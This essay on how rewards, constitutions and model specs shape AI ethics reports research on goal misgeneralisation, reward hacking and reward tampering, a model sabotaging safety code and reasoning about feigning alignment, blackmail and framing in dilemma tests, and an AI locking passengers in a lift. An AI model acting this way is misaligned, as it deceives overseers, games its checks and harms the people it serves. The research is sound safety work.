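Under the hospital's rubric, training teaches the chatbot to tell the truth if the grader takes "harm" to mean only injury, but to lie if the grader also counts distress. The hospital may never learn which meaning the grader used.

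### What developers do with their constitutions and specifications

Several developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave. They describe these documents in different ways, and not always as the equivalent of a reward function.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) states that the company uses the document at various stages of training. Claude, its language model, uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data:

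- material that helps a model to learn and understand the constitution;
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant;
- replies that fit its values;
- rankings of possible replies.

Only the rankings have the form a reward model needs. A developer can use the rest, without scores, as text for a model to study or imitate. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that earlier versions were lists of separate rules, while the new one explains the reasons behind its principles so that Claude can apply them to new situations. A model that learns by reading can use these explanations, but it is less clear how a grader should use them to choose between two replies. Anthropic limits the constitution to its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

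OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The clearest public case of OpenAI turning written policy into reward is in an earlier paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues. They first trained a model on examples of reasoning that drew on the text of OpenAI's safety policies, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from a grader model that was given the relevant policies. Those policies covered particular kinds of unsafe request, so the paper doesn't show that the whole Model Spec serves as a reward.

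On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. This tells developers which effects a model should consider, but not which of them are harms. For example, the patient's distress at an honest reply and anger on discovering a lie are both foreseeable.

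凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, and that the company is exploring new ways to train them to follow it. So the Model Spec is best understood as a statement of the intended goal. Someone still has to derive rewards or other training data from it, and may do that badly.

Examples might help a grader more than definitions, because they show where a boundary runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the spec's new examples several considerations support the same answer, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example in which honesty, kindness and the patient's wishes all favour the same reply gives no guidance on what to do when they conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices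 for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have had little independent guidance on writing model specs, and list eight open problems.

### How consistently do graders apply ethical words?

He and colleagues tested this directly by rewording each of 56 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution as a rule, such as "your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". They then had five language models from the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

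For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One requires a response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

A panel of five counts as split if even one judge dissents, so these figures sound worse than they are. If each judge independently gave the usual verdict 87% of the time, the panel would split in about half the conversations. A split in 85% of them corresponds to judges that give the usual verdict only about 68% of the time, which is poor for a question with two possible answers.

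The rewording probably also added to the disagreement. Under the original principles, a grader chooses the better of two replies, which is usually possible. Under the reworded rules, a grader must decide whether a single reply complies, but most conversations have nothing to do with equality. It is hard to judge, for example, whether a soup recipe clearly recognises a right to fair treatment. He and colleagues also point out a related weakness in Constitutional AI, which picks a principle at random without checking whether it applies to the conversation.

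They also found that when a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five judges favoured the broad reading on average. But most of them favoured the narrow reading of the rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm. A developer who changes the judge or adds a second principle can therefore change what "harm" means in training without rewording that rule.

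Reading a rule broadly can have odd results. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Asimov's rule that a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and an order for everyone to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to protect them. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

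Longer and more careful documents don't remove the problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values. Three leading models then judged whether replies to these scenarios complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The models agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same passages differently.

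### Who settles the reading?

Courts have worked on this difficulty for centuries, and He and colleagues borrow two of their remedies. The first is to tell the judges how to interpret a rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal practice, such as to read a rule narrowly or to read it according to its broad purpose. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, giving all the judges the same instruction generally made their verdicts more consistent. Many of the instructions helped with some rules, but only a few helped with others.

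The second remedy, which also worked, is to rewrite the rule. One model applied each rule under all 12 instructions, and another revised the wording until the verdicts agreed more often. This is explication done by a machine, and Carnap's criterion of similarity still applies. A rule that forbids "physical injury" will get more consistent verdicts than one that forbids "harm", but it doesn't cover insults. The researchers' formula can include a penalty for changing a rule too much, but someone has to decide how much change is too much.

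Disagreement between graders at least shows a developer where a word is vague. A single grader gives one verdict each time, and the developer may not notice that the word could be read differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this danger with an example from law. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over whether the word covers installing a trampoline in the ground. Asking this assumes that there is one correct answer. A model's reply then presents one view of what the term should cover as if it were a fact about English, and leaves out the rival readings that the parties were arguing about.

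Newsom could read the answers, and the parties' lawyers could dispute them, but a grader used in training may give millions of verdicts that nobody reads. This weakens the main advantage of written principles, that the people affected can inspect them and object. Even if patients read the hospital's rubric and agreed with every line, the chatbot could still lie to them about the nurse.

The hospital can reduce that risk by collecting people's judgements of specific cases along with its principles. It could ask patients and staff whether telling someone a distressing truth counts as harm in a few hundred varied situations, and reject any grader that disagrees with their answers too often. It would have to choose the situations well, because a grader can agree with people on ordinary cases but disagree on the one that training later exploits.

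## Would a correct reward be enough?

Suppose the hospital's reward gives the correct score to every situation the robot could meet. The robot still learns only from the scores for situations that come up in training. A neural network has to generalise from those situations to all the others, and it can do so in more than one way.

For example, the hospital wants the robot to help patients who need it. In the training ward, a patient's call light is on whenever they need help, and only then. "Help people in need" and "go to the lights" therefore lead to the same actions, rewards and changes to the network. But if a patient in another ward has fallen out of reach of the call button, a robot that has learned to go to the lights would drive past. The reward function would correctly penalise this, but by then training may be over and nobody may be calculating rewards.

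### The agent that ran past the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its reward expresses. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, it scores badly even on the reward that trained it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

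Their best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, which is accurate if the goal is to get the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

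A success rate alone can hide this, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. A baseline agent got the moved coin 55.5% of the time, and the trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the trained agent's score of about 59% might think it had half learned the right goal.

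Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which took one key each. It trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

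The keys example is probably the closest parallel to an ethical failure, because the agent learned to pursue a means as if it were the end. A robot that has to fetch a nurse before a patient can get help might similarly learn to gather nurses as a goal in itself.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a course of events $\tau$. They calculate $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability that something pursuing a reward would produce it, averaged over possible rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, the probability that an arbitrary policy without a goal would. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and yet, on average,

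$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid, one agent reliably walked to where its goal used to be. This behaviour was about eight million times more probable under a goal-directed explanation than under an explanation without a goal. Another agent had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and for that agent the explanation without a goal was more probable. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so nobody could run it on a hospital robot.

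### More varied training helps, if designers know what to vary

In CoinRun, goal generalisation improved greatly when the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another version, in which the coin always appeared somewhere in the rightmost 20% of the level. Agents trained this way could find coins anywhere.

The difference in reward was surprisingly small. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about half of the random levels, it loses 10 points in 1% of all levels, which lowers its average return from 10 to 9.9. Few designers would notice that difference on a chart of training progress. In the maze, however, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

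But the researchers knew which two things they had correlated. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whatever is easier than the intended goal, for instance because it uses simpler features or comes up more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who care about food and love. A designer can't always guess such substitutes in advance, so the 2023 CoinRun study tried a method that didn't require guessing. Its agent kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and the study reports that the agent generalised to pursuing the coin.

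If a nurse supplies the scores, the robot receives a score only when a nurse can see what it did. Following "be considerate" therefore gets the same score as following "be considerate when someone is watching" in every scored case, which makes the two goals especially hard to separate in ethical training. Adding more scored cases helps only if some come from observers the robot can't detect.

### Does an agent pursue its reward at all?

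Even in CoinRun, the agent's goal is hard to identify. The agent was trained using two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place the critic rated highest. So the two networks had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

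In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that people expect otherwise because they misunderstand what reward does. The commonest way to train a policy directly changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, A\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s),$$

where $A$ is how much better the return was than expected and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a robot has a single weight, and helps with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it helps half the time. It picks up a walking stick and does 1 point better than expected. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight rises to 0.25 and the probability of helping to 56%. The reward has now done its work. The policy doesn't receive it as an input, and the finished robot would behave the same if the hospital stopped calculating rewards.

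On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever processes led to it. Suppose someone rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were active just before it, which are those for recognising litter and picking it up. If the robot later discovers that the button changes its weights, it still has no motive to press the button itself, unless training has already strengthened a tendency to seek the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up litter.

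Turner argued that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. This was a reply to the objection that training selects policies for high reward, so it should eventually select ones that pursue reward. In CoinRun, for example, running to the right earned exactly as much reward in training as pursuing the coin or the points.

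Turner also concluded that if reward acts as a teaching schedule, a designer should ask what a machine will learn from each reward at the moment it arrives, rather than whether it would be good for the machine to maximise that reward. This challenges most of the work on ethical rewards. On this view, a crude reward could train a machine better than one that states the hospital's values perfectly.

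### Which algorithms does the argument cover?

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a counter-argument by the writer Gwern, who holds that agents optimise reward under a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that plans, using a model of its reward to predict how much each possible course of action would bring and picking the highest. If an engineer edits the reward function, the planner will soon behave differently, whereas a trained policy will behave as before until more training changes it. Turner, whose argument was about trained policies, allowed that some planners do optimise reward.

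Q-learning with a table of estimates is another exception, because it provably finds the policy with the highest return if it tries every action in every state often enough. If one of those actions is pressing the reward button, the robot will learn to press it. Turner thought this was irrelevant to practical systems because no real robot tries every action in every state, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

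The 2022 argument assumed an agent that starts training with no knowledge of reward. Turner later acknowledged that this is a difficulty for language models, which have already processed a great deal of text about reward, including stories of machines that crave it. Training could therefore strengthen a tendency that is already there. Turner now thinks pursuit of reward for its own sake is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

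There is a little evidence on this. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could game, starting with flattery and moving on to more blatant cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in well under 1% of trials. The low rate fits Turner's prediction, but the model did sometimes tamper with its reward without being trained to. Most cheating by current models is different. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to do its task, which doesn't show that it is aiming for the reward itself.

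### Would a machine seize its own reward signal?

The older version of this dispute concerns much more capable machines. According to Abel and colleagues' 2016 work on hidden ethical utilities, Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that reinforcement learning is the wrong basis for an ethical machine, because a sufficiently intelligent agent that maximises reward would cheat by altering the signal. Daniel Dewey had objected in 2011 that such agents are built to maximise numbers and people don't treat their goals that way, so something more is needed to align the two.

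Abel and colleagues reply that Bostrom's argument applies only to an agent that doesn't know its reward function and tries to maximise the rewards it observes. Other agents know the function and use it to judge their plans. In symbols, the two kinds maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t o_t\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $o_t$ is the number that arrives at step $t$ and $R$ is the function as it stands now.

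Suppose a robot can earn 10 points at every step by doing its medicine rounds, or can break into the hospital's computer and make it send 1,000 points at every step forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that maximises the reward it receives expects 100 points from the rounds and 10,000 from the break-in. An agent that uses its current reward function to evaluate both futures assigns 100 to the rounds and 0 to the break-in, so it has no reason to break in, because then no patient would receive any medicine.

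| Kind of agent | How it chooses | Would it seize the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it observes (Bostrom's target) | Predicts the numbers that will arrive | Yes, if it can and foresees the result |
| Knows its reward function (Abel and colleagues' reply) | Applies the function to predicted events | No, since the function gives no credit for it |
| Policy shaped by past rewards (Turner's argument) | Does what training has strengthened | Only if training has strengthened something that leads to it |

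The reply is sound for the agents it covers, but knowing the reward function only protects the signal from tampering. If the function deducts points for complaints entered on a tablet, a robot that knows this can still avoid the deductions by moving the tablet. To prevent this, the function would have to refer to the residents' distress itself, and the robot would have to be able to judge that distress.

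It is also unclear what the robot could know when its rewards are a nurse's scores, because there may be no function apart from the scores. Abel and colleagues' design handles this better than a plain reward does, because their agent treats people's reactions as evidence about a hidden ethical utility. The agent would gain nothing by forcing a nurse to praise it, provided its model does not treat forced praise as evidence. Abel and colleagues accept Dewey's point that aligning an agent's goals with people's is an open problem, but they don't consider it insurmountable.

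### The same reward can teach different lessons

Experiments with language models give more direct evidence that a reward doesn't determine what a model learns from it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with a success code before the tests can fail. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those tricks.

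The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it worked on a safety research project, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage the code, so that the code would be worse at detecting such cheating. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, in half of its responses it reasoned privately about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

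The researchers then added a line to the training instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though training with and without the line gave the same reward for much the same behaviour. Probably the model had learned to link cheating with other bad conduct from the text it was trained on, and presenting the cheating as acceptable weakened that link.

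MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating easy, so their figures don't show how often this happens by accident. Their reward was also faulty. But if the framing of a task changes what a model learns from a bad reward, it could presumably also change what a model learns from a good one. Given the same rewards for honesty, a model might learn either to be honest or to satisfy whoever is marking it.

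### Examples of good conduct or reasons for it?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked what kind of training carries over to new situations. Their main tests put Anthropic's model Claude into fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests:

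| Examples used in training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |
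| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | about 3 million | 19% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation did little by themselves. Adding reasons did much more. The results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The advice is the most interesting case because it resembles the tests so little. A person faces the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, whereas in the tests Claude has to act.

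Training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but, much as in CoinRun, did not improve results on separate audits of other behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier public model trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

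Most of these experiments used imitation, without a reward, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They don't claim that teaching reasons would stop a model from learning to cheat where the reward encourages it, and they think making sure that rewards fit the constitution is still a separate and necessary job. So the results support teaching reasons in addition to using a correct reward, not as a replacement for it.

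In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account of the same company's experience in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which came from older models and a limited set of tests, but it suggests that a method that generalises from advice to blackmail may not generalise to every other situation.

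### Is it ethical, or only in accord with ethics?

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant held that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so the honesty has no moral worth. A robot that hands back a walking stick because doing so once raised its total reward looks rather like this shopkeeper.

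Knoks and Slavkovik give some support to that view. In the philosophy they draw on, a reason can explain why an act is right, justify it to other people and guide whoever is deciding. A reward guides training, but is of little use as a justification. They observe that we readily accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves us a vegan lunch, but expect more from a machine. Their analysis also shows that the mathematics contributes little here, because nothing in the learning algorithm makes a reward a moral one. When they replace a reward that stands for an agent's self-interest with a separate moral reward, the same concepts apply to the system in the same way.

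Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders disagree, and count anything as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whatever goes on inside it. This has appeal for the patient, since a returned stick is just as useful whatever the robot's motive. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that some people may find the definition too broad, perhaps because it includes simple animals. But they think everyone should accept that a machine's actions can be harmful or beneficial, even if nobody can hold the machine responsible for them.

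If Turner is right, the comparison with the shopkeeper is also less damaging than it looks. The shopkeeper sets the price with profit in mind, but a trained robot may have nothing like reward in mind when it picks up the stick. Some children who are praised for sharing grow up to share because other people are hungry. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, although he added that a just person chooses them for their own sake. So a robot that learned from rewards may still act for the right reasons, depending on what it is responding to.

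Someone who cares only about effects should still want to know why an agent behaves well. The CoinRun agent behaved correctly in every training level, and its mistake showed only when the coin was moved. Kant's shopkeeper would presumably overcharge a tourist who will never come back. If a robot picks up walking sticks because patients need them, it should also pick up a dropped hearing aid, even when nobody else is in the corridor. A hospital can test whether it does so without any theory of motives.

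Asking the machine for its reasons is less reliable. After training on ethical advice, Kutasov's model rejected blackmail as manipulative, whereas earlier models had often reasoned their way to committing it. But the training changed the model's explanations as well as its conduct, so the reasons it gives may not be what caused its decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That makes the written reasons weaker evidence, and it is one reason Lindsey's team wants to inspect models' internal activity directly.

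The two sides would still disagree about two robots that behave identically in every possible situation, where one acts out of concern for patients and the other has no concern. On Floridi and Sanders's definition, both are moral agents and neither is better. A Kantian would deny that the second robot's help has moral worth, and would need convincing that the first robot's concern amounts to recognising a duty.
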